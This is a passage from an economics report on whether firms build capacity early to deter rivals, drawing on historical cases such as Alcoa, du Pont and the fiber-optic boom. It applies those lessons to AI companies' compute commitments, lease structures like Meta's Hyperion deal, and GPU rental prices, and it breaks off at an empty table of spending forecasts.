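The larger firm would pay up to 10 to build the plant rather than let its rival build it, while the smaller firm would pay only 7.5. As in Gilbert and Newbery's argument about patents, the larger firm has more to lose from competition. But if nobody else will build, the plant is worth only 5 to either firm. If it costs 6, each firm should build only if it expects that the other otherwise would. Ghemawat treated the choice as an auction for a plant that somebody will build, so his model explains which firm preempts but not whether its rival would really have built the plant.

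Rosenbaum, in *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, used market and cost data to argue that du Pont, the low-cost producer, could have expanded enough to hold the price at a level where rivals would not expand. But demand did not grow between 1972 and 1977, and the older plants that du Pont had expected to close stayed open. Du Pont's market share in 1978 was 43%, below the 52% it had planned, and it indefinitely postponed a second production line at De Lisle. By late 1977 nobody expected rivals to expand, and by 1985 five domestic competitors had left the industry. Du Pont's plant may have contributed to these outcomes, but so may weak demand, more expensive ore and pollution rules.

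### Separating deterrence from ordinary growth

Firms often have spare capacity even when they aren't trying to keep competitors out. *Chronic Excess Capacity in U.S. Industry* (1986) found that most American industries held far more capital than their output required. One likely reason was the fixed cost of operating at a minimum scale. Researchers studying deterrence therefore need to estimate how much capacity firms would have built anyway.

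Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, tested whether established firms in 38 chemical industries built excess capacity to keep newcomers out. The study used statistical models of when firms invest, along with individual cases, to compare established firms with newcomers, which have little reason to build for that purpose. If established firms were trying to deter entry, they should have built earlier or more than newcomers in similar conditions. In general they did not, and Lieberman concluded that firms rarely built excess capacity for this reason.

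This is the broadest evidence against the idea that firms commonly stockpile capacity as a threat. But it covers mature industries with fairly standard products, and it shows what is typical, so there may be exceptions. It also concerns excess capacity, so it does not rule out Alcoa's method of building just ahead of demand and then using all the capacity it built.

A companion article, Lieberman's *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), examined how established firms responded to newcomers in the markets for 39 products. In industries with few producers, established firms invested faster after a newcomer entered but less when another established firm expanded. Industries with many producers did not have this pattern. Significant excess capacity followed entry in the industries with few producers, so it came from fighting newcomers already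 in the market, not from trying to keep them out.

Two later studies found stronger signs of deterrence by measuring the threat of entry directly. Dafny (2005), as summarized in *Market Foreclosure*, studied American hospitals that performed a test for irregular heart rhythms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, had signaled that it would probably pay more for the test. Hospitals already offering it had time to perform more tests before the higher payment attracted competitors.

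Dafny's test relies on firms gaining most from deterring entry when the threat is moderate. The slides illustrate this with a firm that can build 40, 44 or 48 units. If entering the market costs a newcomer 500, the firm cannot profitably keep it out and does best with 40 units. At an entry cost of 600, the firm builds 48 and the newcomer stays away. At 700, the firm builds 44, as it would with no potential rival, and the newcomer still stays away. Ordinary growth in demand would not produce this rise and fall in investment. Dafny compared hospitals facing different numbers of potential entrants and found evidence of investment to deter entry. Preemptive entry among American drive-in theaters between 1945 and 1957 was likewise most likely in medium-sized markets.

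Cookson (2018), in *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence*, studied how established American casinos responded to plans for new casinos, including plans that failed. The established casinos added physical capacity in response to planned entry, and this helped keep newcomers out. The timing of an expansion is weak evidence of deterrence by itself, because a promising local market could attract a new casino and also lead the old one to expand. The failed plans are more informative, since strong local demand should have helped them succeed.

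These results are compatible with Lieberman's because the markets differ. A casino or hospital serves a limited area, often knows its likely competitors, and can fill much of the remaining market with one expansion. A chemical producer usually sells over a wider area and may not know who will enter next.

### When many firms build at once

In a growing market with several capable firms, the main danger is that they all build for the same customers. *The Capacity Expansion Process in a Growing Oligopoly* studied this problem among corn millers adding capacity for high-fructose corn syrup, then a new sweetener. A firm deciding how much to build should forecast the industry's total capacity, assuming that its rivals are making the same calculation. If it gets this wrong and the industry overbuilds, the price is likely to fall close to the running cost, leaving little to pay for the plants. Corn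 was a running cost and a large part of the total cost of the syrup, so the price could not fall very far. Running costs are a much smaller part of the total for a cable or a data center, so prices could fall further.

Long-distance fiber-optic cable is the best-known case of building ahead of demand. After the US Congress opened telephone markets to more competition in 1996, companies including Qwest, Level 3, Global Crossing, Williams and WorldCom laid overlapping networks, largely with borrowed money. By 2001 the United States had roughly 40 million miles of fiber strand. Widely quoted estimates from the time put the share in use at 5% or less.

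The builders had relied on a badly mistaken forecast. Executives and officials often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. In 1998 the researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the popular claim implies almost 2,000-fold growth, while the researchers' estimate implies eightfold growth. The industry overbuilt even though demand was growing very fast. Better optical equipment made the glut worse by allowing each strand of fiber to carry many more signals.

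The unused share of fiber overstates the waste. Most of the cost of a cable comes from digging the trench and obtaining the right to use the land, so it made sense for a company to lay many more strands than it needed at first. It could put off buying the costly equipment that sends light through the extra strands until customers appeared. The serious mistake was digging so many parallel routes, each financed on the expectation of winning customers that the other builders were also counting on.

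Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers bore much of the loss, and the companies that gained most from the cables were largely not the ones that had paid for them. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority of it for $250 million. WorldCom followed in July 2002, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy, though accounting fraud also contributed to its collapse. Level 3 survived and bought several rivals' networks, including Global Crossing's in 2011. Google began acquiring unused fiber in the mid-2000s, and cheap capacity later helped video streaming and cloud computing grow.

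In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, Wang and Chen (2026) draw a similar lesson from the internet boom, that a technology can transform the economy while many of the companies behind it are overvalued. They argue that parts of the AI industry are overvalued too, and name speculative data center projects as one weak spot. The largest suppliers of AI infrastructure, by contrast, already have high revenues and profits.

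### Comparing these industries with compute

| Case | Rivals | Life of the asset | Ease of resale | Growth of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum, 1912–1934 | importers only | long | poor; Alcoa itself bought the remains of one abandoned plant | about 10% a year, judging by Alcoa's output |
| Titanium dioxide, 1972–1977 | six smaller producers | 13 years in du Pont's accounts | poor | none, after forecasts of strong growth |
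| Long-distance fiber, 1996–2002 | many | 20 years or more for the cable | possible, at a small fraction of the cost | traffic doubled about once a year |
| AI compute | several large developers | three to seven years for servers, longer for buildings and power | good, unless many sell at once | fast |

Data centers may use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Wang and Chen cite. This growth of about 14% a year is a cautious estimate of growth in demand for compute. The amount of computing should grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more with the same power.

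The leading AI developers probably can't leave rivals as little room as Alcoa and du Pont did. Alcoa had no domestic competitor, and du Pont had much lower costs than anyone else. Du Pont's plan also depended on the market having room for only one more efficient plant. Fast-growing demand gives a well-funded rival more openings, as in Novy-Marx's model.

Lieberman's finding about newcomers may be more relevant. In concentrated chemical industries, established producers partly made room for one another's expansion but built faster when an outsider entered. If the established cloud companies behaved the same way, they would build more in response to a developer such as OpenAI, which began by renting compute and later arranged huge sites of its own, than in response to another expansion by Microsoft or Amazon. The comparison is loose because cloud companies rent compute to AI developers, whereas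 chemical producers did not usually supply new competitors with what they needed to compete.

The casino and hospital studies apply best where electricity is scarce, because a developer that reserves a region's spare grid capacity can shut out an identifiable competitor. This only keeps the competitor out of that region.

The fiber boom most closely resembles AI in the number of builders and their shared forecast, but fiber lasts much longer than chips. Suppose demand arrives four years later than expected, and each asset loses value evenly over its life. A cable that lasts 25 years would still have 84% of its value, a chemical plant with du Pont's 13-year accounting life would have 69%, and servers that last seven years would have 43%. Servers that last three years would have none. Whoever bought the fiber cheaply could afford to wait for customers, but an owner of idle chips has to use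 them or rent them out almost at once.

A glut of compute would speed up AI development sooner than the fiber glut helped the internet, and for a shorter time. Because installed servers cost little to run, their owners would have reason to cut rental prices sharply, and researchers and small developers could afford experiments that only the largest companies can afford now. Most of those chips would be obsolete within a few years. The land, buildings and grid connections would remain, as the trenches and cables did after 2002, and whoever bought the sites cheaply could install new chips without waiting years for power.

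## What AI companies have said and signed

A competition case made du Pont's internal papers public, so economists know in unusual detail why it built early. AI developers' plans are still mostly private, so the best evidence of their motives is what executives tell investors and the contracts their companies have signed. The contracts are stronger evidence because breaking one costs money.

### Why executives build early

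In July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) that investing too little in AI was a much greater risk than investing too much. He argued that Alphabet could put surplus infrastructure to other uses for years, while failing to stay at the front would do the company more harm.

A standard formula for ordering stock under uncertain demand shows how much spare capacity this belief could justify. If each missing unit costs *u* and each idle unit costs *o*, a company should build enough to meet demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*). If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, and a missing unit costs four times as much as an idle one, the company should build 80 units, though average demand would be 50. It would then have idle capacity four times out of five.

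A compute shortage can cost a developer more when a competitor has room, because customers may leave for good, whereas they may have to wait if every developer has run out. Suppose this raises the cost of a missing unit from 1.5 times that of an idle one to 4 times. The best capacity then rises from 60 units to 80. But a rival with spare compute also takes some of the demand, which lowers the best capacity. Pichai did not explain how Alphabet weighed these costs, but his wish to stay at the front suggests that rivals affected the decision.

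Mark Zuckerberg was more explicit on Meta's October 2025 earnings call, saying the right strategy was to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to prepare for the most optimistic forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Meta, 2025). He noted that some people expected it in a few years and others in five, seven or more. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its core business, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2025). In the worst case, according to Longport's summary of his remarks, Meta would have built a few years early and would bear some depreciation while it grew into the capacity.

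This is a growth option with a fallback, and whether to buy early depends as much on the fallback as on the forecast. In the earlier example, a unit of compute costs 100 now or 160 later and resells for 60, so buying early is worthwhile if the chance of a new use is above 40%. If Meta's advertising business could get 80 of value from a spare unit, the threshold would drop to 25%. A company that sells only AI models has no other business that could use the spare compute.

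Zuckerberg also said that Meta expected to have an "industry-leading amount of compute". He presented this as an expectation rather than a target, and explained that Meta was building early because it was uncertain when superintelligence would arrive. A company that made having the most compute its target would have to buy more whenever a rival did, and two companies with that target could never both meet it.

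OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made a similar case in November 2025, writing on X that having too little compute was a more likely and more serious risk for the company than having too much. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualized revenue was around $20 billion. He argued that the company had to start immediately because large projects take so long to build.

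Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave a more cautious account in January 2026. She wrote that capacity is sometimes ahead of use and sometimes behind it, and that OpenAI commits money in stages as it sees signs of demand. By her figures, the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue per gigawatt therefore stayed at around $10 billion, which suggests OpenAI was not building up a large stock of unused compute. But these figures cover only installed compute, and most of the compute Altman described was for later years.

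In spring 2026, Particle News cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had missed internal targets and had roughly $600 billion in future compute commitments. That is about $800 billion less than the earlier total, but the two figures may cover different periods and kinds of agreement, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI canceled orders. Executives use the word "commitment" loosely, and a headline figure can include agreements that are not yet binding.

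Investors, suppliers and rivals listen to these statements. Investors want to know why the spending will pay off, and suppliers are deciding whether to build factories. An executive who sounds confident may persuade a chipmaker to expand, which helps the executive's company, but may also persuade a rival to order more. US securities law punishes false statements but gives considerable protection to forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Executives also have little reason to tell shareholders that their company is copying a competitor. The statements show that executives are willing to defend buying ahead in public, but they are weaker evidence of why a company placed any particular order.

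### The risk of buying too much

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the opposing argument in February 2026, when Patel asked him why he did not buy more compute if he thought AGI was near. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and then to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder. Building and reserving a data center takes one to two years, Fortune (2026) reported, so the company has to choose its capacity long before it knows whether this growth will last.

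If Anthropic's annual revenue grew tenfold each year from $10 billion, it would reach $100 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Amodei said that if the company ordered $1 trillion of compute on that basis, "no force on Earth" could save it from bankruptcy even if revenue reached $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would be only $250 billion in 2027, a quarter of the compute bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion.

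Amodei argued for caution because a breakthrough in AI could take years to bring in money, not because he doubted the technology. A developer can therefore be right about when powerful AI will arrive and still go bankrupt because customers adopt it slowly. In the formula for uncertain demand, the cost of an idle unit is no longer constant, because beyond some point one more unit can bankrupt the company.

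Fear of bankruptcy limits how much compute a developer buys, even when its rivals are buying heavily. It limits a young company much more than Alphabet, whose existing businesses can cover the loss if it buys too much, so the two can order very different amounts based on the same forecast. If the optimistic forecast proves correct, the cautious developer will be short of compute and may have to rent it from richer competitors.

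Amodei had his own reasons to argue for restraint, since Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for investors' money. The Decoder interpreted his remarks as criticism of OpenAI's purchases. Anthropic was also buying a lot of compute. In October 2025 it announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Amodei's hypothetical $1 trillion order shows that he saw an upper limit on buying ahead, but it doesn't show how close Anthropic was to that limit.

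### High-Flyer's spare chips

High-Flyer, a Chinese trading firm that picks investments by computer, bought a large stock of AI chips before it began building language models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the purchases to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in May 2023. The firm had about 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. It spent nearly 200 million yuan on its first large cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, which had about 1,100 GPUs. In 2021 it invested 1 billion yuan in Fire-Flyer 2, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the firm's engineers, confirms the number of A100s.

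Liang told 36Kr that trading alone would have needed very few GPUs, and he attributed the larger purchases mainly to curiosity about what AI could do. He also thought the financial risk was modest, because people still used old Nvidia chips and High-Flyer had recovered a good part of what it paid for the ones it retired. Buying early as an option makes more sense under these conditions, when nobody can yet specify the use but the chips can be resold at a good price if no use appears.

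In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the A100 to China. Buyers there who had waited could no longer get the chip through ordinary channels at any price. In the earlier numerical example, buying early is justified if the chance of a new use is at least 40%, but a 17% chance is enough if nobody can buy later. High-Flyer had ordered its chips before the restriction, and Liang did not claim to have predicted the restriction.

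High-Flyer founded DeepSeek, its language model company, in 2023. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early family of models that the company trained on A100s and on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. The stock therefore helped DeepSeek start quickly. But the company trained DeepSeek-V3, the model that brought it wide attention at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so the chips from 2021 alone do not explain its later success.

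Like Meta's doubled order in 2022, High-Flyer's purchase was a successful bet that its owner described afterwards. It still shows that buying ahead can intensify the AI race even when rivalry did not motivate the purchase. High-Flyer was not competing with AI developers in 2021, but its chips made it easier for the company to become an AI developer two years later.

### Promises worth $3.2 trillion

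By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases, energy and other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases that had not yet begun made up $1.3 trillion and other purchases $1.9 trillion, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same count.

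These promises have grown quickly. *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) calculated that leases and purchases together came to only $206 billion in the five companies' 2022 accounts. At the end of 2025, leases not yet begun came to $662 billion on their own, according to a Moody's report covered by GlobeSt (2026). Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put that figure at $1.09 trillion in August, and Bloomberg's October count of $1.3 trillion was about double the amount ten months earlier.

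Meta's lease and contract commitments nearly doubled in six months. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's accounts for the end of March, lists $183 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $238 billion of other contracts that Meta cannot cancel. By the end of September, those figures had risen to $356 billion and $455 billion.

The totals are difficult to compare, as Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, showed from the companies' September filings.

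| Company | Leases not yet begun | Purchase commitments | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $130.5 billion | $924.4 billion | open orders, and multi-year contracts at their maximum where price or volume can vary |
| Meta | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | contracts it cannot cancel, at their minimum where amounts can vary |
| Amazon | $164.9 billion | $254.4 billion | contracts at their minimum, without ordinary orders that it can generally cancel |

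If a contract lets the buyer take between $60 billion and $100 billion of equipment, Alphabet would count $100 billion, while Meta or Amazon would count $60 billion. Some of Alphabet's lead over the others may therefore come from its accounting. Microsoft did not publish a total for purchases in September, so Bloomberg used figures from the company's June annual report.

Not all of the money is for AI. Meta's total includes consumer devices, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licenses. The count leaves out the companies' existing leases and debts, and Alphabet and Meta exclude some power contracts with no fixed volume. The count may also include the same compute more than once. Much of what Meta has promised to buy is cloud computing from other companies. If one of the other four provides it, the count may include both Meta's payments to that company and that company's own payments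 for the building and chips it needs to serve Meta.

Even an accurate total of these commitments would not show how much compute the companies had bought ahead of need, because companies have to commit to buildings years in advance even when they already have customers for the capacity. Microsoft warned in its September filing that it may be able to obtain scarce supplies only through long-term purchase commitments. The growth in commitments is therefore good evidence that buyers are reserving supply earlier and for longer, but it does not show how much of that supply they expect to leave unused.

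### Neither debt nor an optional plan

Some commentators called these promises hidden debt. Leung examined one such claim, that the five companies had $1.65 trillion of it in mid-2026. That total consisted entirely of future payments under leases and purchase contracts, which the companies had disclosed in notes to their accounts. Leung found that the companies had borrowed about $430 billion, which the total did not include.

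A borrower owes money it has already received, but a company that orders chips usually owes most of the price only when the supplier delivers them. A tenant records a lease as a liability when the building is ready for use, at a discount because the payments are spread over many years. For example, a lease costing $10 billion a year for 20 years adds $200 billion to a total of promised payments but, at an interest rate of 5%, only about $125 billion to the company's liabilities when the lease begins.

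The companies cannot simply drop these promises as they could a spending forecast. Leung found that the $1.65 trillion excluded voluntary spending but included minimum quantities, cancellation fees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. Alphabet's energy agreements are generally take-or-pay and carry substantial termination fees. Some run for as long as 26 years, with obligations until 2054.

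Some promises to buy compute become binding only when demand is weak. Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing over five years, but it owes less if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. This could cost Meta little or nothing in a boom, but in a slump it would have to take compute that nobody else wanted, probably when it had spare compute of its own. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that some large companies also guarantee the bills of weaker customers that might fail to pay. Such promises help a provider borrow and build earlier, so one company's guarantee can increase the industry's total compute.

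### Hyperion: an option with an exit price

Meta's lease on the Hyperion data center in Louisiana is the best-known example of a contract that resembles an option. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own most of the project, and Meta owns the rest. The joint venture raised about $27 billion by selling bonds, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese report of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Meta will rent the site for four years from 2029 and can extend the lease up to 20 years in total. If it leaves early, it may have to compensate the bondholders for losses.

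Hyperion's rent for the first four years is about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. If the rent stayed the same for 20 years, Meta would pay about $62 billion, but its disclosed lease commitments include only the $12.3 billion. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it thinks a payment is unlikely. The total of promised spending therefore includes much less for Hyperion than Meta could eventually pay.

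Meta can leave the site after four years, but under the guarantee it must pay if the site has lost too much value when it leaves. Without the guarantee, the lease would be an ordinary option, and Meta would stay only if the site was worth the rent. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said that the guarantee covered the first 16 years of operation and that the payment would be capped and would depend on the site's value at the time.

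To illustrate, suppose that Meta has guaranteed a value of $20 billion when the first term ends in 2033, and that the next four years would again cost $12.3 billion. If Meta ignores everything after those four years, its choice is:

| Market value of the site in 2033 | Meta's payment if it leaves | Meta leaves if four more years are worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion or more | nothing | $12.3 billion |
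| $15 billion | $5 billion | $7.3 billion |
| $8 billion | $12 billion | $0.3 billion |

Meta can leave without owing compensation if the site keeps its value, but if the value falls to $8 billion, Meta should stay even if it has almost no use for the site. The example exaggerates this effect if Meta would still owe the same compensation four years later, because staying would only postpone the payment. The example is more realistic if the guarantee shrinks as rent pays off the bonds, or if Meta expects the site's value to recover.

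The cost of leaving depends on why Meta leaves. If its models fail while other developers still need compute, another tenant may take the site and Meta will owe little. If demand for AI falls everywhere, the site will lose value just when Meta wants to leave. This contract could therefore cost Meta more if every developer slowed down at once than if Meta slowed down alone.

Because the rent does not begin until 2029, the deal also gives Meta little flexibility before then, and construction goes ahead even if Meta's need does not grow. Meta can more easily choose how long to stay than stop the site from being built, and by 2033 the compute will exist regardless of who is using it.

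According to GlobeSt, other companies often choose data center leases of about five years instead of the traditional 10 to 15. How much freedom a shorter lease gives the tenant depends on whether it comes with a guarantee like Meta's.

### Building in stages

A developer can also stay flexible by securing land and power early and buying chips last. In July 2024 Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors that the company was keeping data center sites at different stages of development so that it could add capacity quickly if needed, without committing to as much spending in later years.

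Holding an empty site costs much less than holding one filled with servers. Suppose a $38 billion data center consists of $12 billion of land, buildings and power equipment and $26 billion of servers and networking. At Epoch AI's yearly rates of 13% for buildings and 24% for servers, the empty site costs about $1.6 billion a year, and the servers and networking add about $6.2 billion. A developer could hold five empty sites for the cost of one full but idle data center, and fill them with newer chips when it was ready to use them.

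Hyperion partly follows this approach. In its 2025 announcement, Meta said the $27 billion would pay for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The chips are a separate purchase, so Meta can wait to see what it needs and what is on sale before choosing them. The lease still commits Meta to far more than buying an empty field would, because the joint venture is already building the most durable part of the site.

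Ordering chips last works only if the developer can get them when it wants them, and buyers are reserving chips early too. Alphabet has signed long-term agreements that reserve factory capacity for technical equipment and components until 2032. Companies also need long contracts to obtain memory chips, according to Advisor Perspectives. This weakens Amy Hood's argument that Microsoft can order processors late and slow down if demand changes. A company that waits to order chips saves money if supply is plentiful, but in a shortage it may be unable to fill a building that already has power.

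Reserving factory capacity can also worsen a shortage for other buyers, which gives them more reason to sign early. Alphabet's agreements are consistent with this kind of escalation, though a company that only wanted to protect itself against a shortage would sign the same contracts.

### Who is bound, and for how long

Most of the companies' commitments to buy equipment will last a few years, while leases and power contracts can last for decades. Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments, of which $213 billion was due within 12 months of September 2026. Meta had $455 billion, of which $167 billion was due by the end of 2027. Amazon had $160 billion in commitments for property and equipment, almost half of it due by the end of 2027. Some of Meta's leases will run for 30 years after they begin.

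A buyer that signs a contract does not always pay the full amount. Suppliers may agree to deliver late or accept a smaller order to keep a valuable customer, and a buyer can sometimes transfer a lease or rent out the space. This is easier when only one buyer wants to cut back. If every large buyer tries to reduce its orders, suppliers have nobody else to sell to, and many will have debts on new factories. Murugaboopathy warned in the Reuters report that in a slump the companies could be left paying for long-lived capacity that is "difficult to shed".

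In October 2025 Zuckerberg could reasonably describe a pause in building as Meta's fallback, but the company now has less freedom to pause. If Meta had stopped signing contracts in September 2026, it would still have owed the $167 billion due by the end of 2027, plus rent on leases that began in that time. Its compute would also have kept growing for several years as suppliers delivered existing orders.

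The burden also depends on a company's other income. A loss that Alphabet could survive might ruin a company that depends on selling access to its models. Either company's landlords, bondholders and suppliers share the risk, because a bankrupt company cannot pay them in full. They therefore benefit if the company keeps growing, or at least if it can raise more money.

### Do fixed payments drive expansion?

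Fixed payments push a company to keep its existing compute busy, perhaps by cutting prices or training more models, but they should not by themselves make another data center worth building. If Meta has to pay rent in Louisiana whatever it does, it has a strong reason to use the site there, because even work that earns less than the rent reduces the loss. The rent does not make a new site in Texas more profitable.

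An unfinished site is different because the developer has committed only part of the money. Before signing anything, a developer should build the $38 billion data center in the example only if it expects the site to be worth more than that. Once it is committed to paying $12 billion for land, buildings and power, finishing the site makes sense if the result will be worth more than the remaining $26 billion for equipment. If the expected value then fell to $30 billion, the developer would still buy the equipment, even though it would not have started the project at that value. The pressure to finish is weaker if the developer can sell or rent out the empty site.

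Buying in stages can make a developer more likely to finish what it has started, even though each stage gives it a chance to stop. In September 2026, Alphabet had $145 billion of assets not yet in service, mostly technical infrastructure under construction or assembly. It has already spent that money, so it will probably finish most of these projects even if its forecasts get somewhat worse.

Heavy debts can also lead a company to take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose a developer owes 60. If it stops expanding, it will have only 50, all of which will go to its lenders. If it expands, it has a 20% chance of ending up with 150 and an 80% chance of 20. The average outcome of expanding is 46, which is worse than stopping, but the owners' average return rises from 0 to 18 because they keep 90 if the gamble succeeds. The lenders' average recovery falls from 50 to 28, so they will try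 to prevent the expansion if they can.

For a healthy company, fixed payments more often limit expansion, because the same money cannot pay for new sites. By October 2026 Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, were spending more cash than their businesses generated, according to IT之家. Oracle had started doing so earlier. It told investors that it would ask suppliers for financing and customers for advance payments to reduce how much of its own money it had to put up at the start of a project. It expected its free cash flow to turn positive again by 2028. These arrangements let Oracle keep building, but they give suppliers and customers more influence over how much it builds.

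## Market data on use, prices and rivals' responses

A signed contract is good evidence that a company wants compute, but poor evidence of whether it will use the compute or how its rivals will react. Market data show fairly clearly that owners use or rent out most of their chips, but the data on rivals' reactions are much harder to interpret.

### Full data centers, underused chips

The big cloud companies report a shortage of computing capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had grown 48% in a year, and Google Cloud's had more than doubled. In January, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) had described AI infrastructure as "broadly at full capacity" in *Artificial Intelligence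 and the US Economy*.

Companies that sell compute benefit from calling it scarce, so rental prices are a useful check on that claim. The H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, has the best record of rental prices. The first two prices below come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* and the last two from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

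| Date | What the price measures | Price per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | one-year contracts | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | one-year contracts | $2.35 |
| October 2026 | completed transactions | $2.74 |
| October 2026 | median advertised rate | $3.53 |

The rise in rents since March is approximate because the measures differ. But rents for an aging chip normally fall as better chips arrive, and a large stock of idle chips offered for rent would have made them fall faster.

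Customers may not use all the GPU capacity they rent, even when prices are high. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers who had some would not give it up even after prices rose. Gil reported in *GPU Cloud Pricing in 2026* that GPU utilization averaged 5% across more than 23,000 customer clusters. At that rate, a customer paying $2.74 an hour spends about $55 for each hour of useful work. Gil's company, Cast AI, sells software that reduces this kind of waste, and its data probably describe ordinary businesses better than frontier developers. Still, cloud customers may hold some of the compute acquired ahead of need, and a cloud company would count those chips as fully used because someone is paying for them.

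A low utilization figure can also mean that chips are busy but inefficient. Baxtel, a data center information site, cited a report that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a "model FLOPs utilization" of about 11%, compared with roughly 40% at its competitors. This figure is the share of a chip's theoretical computing power that goes into the model's own calculations, so a chip that runs all day can score 11% if it spends most of its time waiting for data. At these rates, xAI would need about 3.6 times as many chips as a competitor to do the same work.

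Leaving chips idle is expensive when rents are high. An H100 costs about $0.32 an hour to run, based on the electricity and operations assumptions in Matsuoka (2026), *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. An owner who leaves one idle gives up about $2.40 an hour at October's transaction price, or $21,000 a year. An owner holding 100,000 in reserve would give up about $2.1 billion a year. An owner might accept that loss to be ready for a breakthrough, but few companies could ignore it.

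### A surplus that other companies want

Bloomberg reported on 1 July 2026 that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess compute (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Four weeks later, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said the company was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He did not give the bidders' names, the prices or the amount of compute.

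Posted rental prices make the claim plausible. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs cost about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building, and $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies were asking $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack. Large customers negotiate discounts, but even at half the lowest posted price, a fully rented rack would repay its cost in about a year and a half.

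Demand from other companies makes spare compute less costly to hold, because the buyer can resell what it doesn't use. In the earlier example, a unit cost 100 now or 160 later and resold for 60, so buying early paid only if the chance of a new use was above 40%. If the unit resells for 120, the buyer gains 20 even if no use ever appears. But the resale price is high because so many developers are short of compute. If they have all bought too much and the price drops to 20, buying early pays only if the chance of a new use was above 57%. A developer that counts on today's resale price is therefore relying on other developers' demand as well as its own.

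An analyst asked why Meta would sell compute while also buying it from other companies. Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". He thought selling all of Meta's compute for a quick profit would be foolish, because models built with it should earn several times more. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, added that capacity available soon was generally worth more than capacity available later. It can therefore make sense for a company to rent out chips this year while ordering more for 2028.

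SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has rented compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 under agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-offering documents, quoted by Willison (2026). Matsuoka described the deal as a lease of all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 200,000 AI chips, but the filing also mentions capacity at Colossus 2. If the deal covers 220,000 to 240,000 chips, Anthropic is paying roughly $7 to $8 an hour for each, far above the going rate for an H100, though some of the chips are probably newer models. SpaceX has also signed leases with Google and the developer Reflection AI, according to Matsuoka.

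Tom's Hardware gave two possible reasons for xAI's surplus. Grok may have had fewer users than xAI had built for, or the mix of chip types in Colossus 1 may have made it poorly suited to training models. xAI bought ahead of need in the usual sense only in the first case. Either way, a company trying to deprive its rivals of compute would not have rented them a data center. The notice period lets SpaceX take the chips back within three months if it finds a better use for them.

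xAI's surplus compute has sped up a competitor, Anthropic, which could not have built a comparable site in 2026. Without xAI's early purchase, Anthropic would have had to wait for that compute. A stockpile can therefore speed up AI development even if its owner falls behind.

### Spending forecasts that rise together

The four largest hyperscalers all expected to spend more in 2026 than they had forecast in January. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled their capex guidance for the year, shown here in billions of dollars:

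| Date of forecast | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
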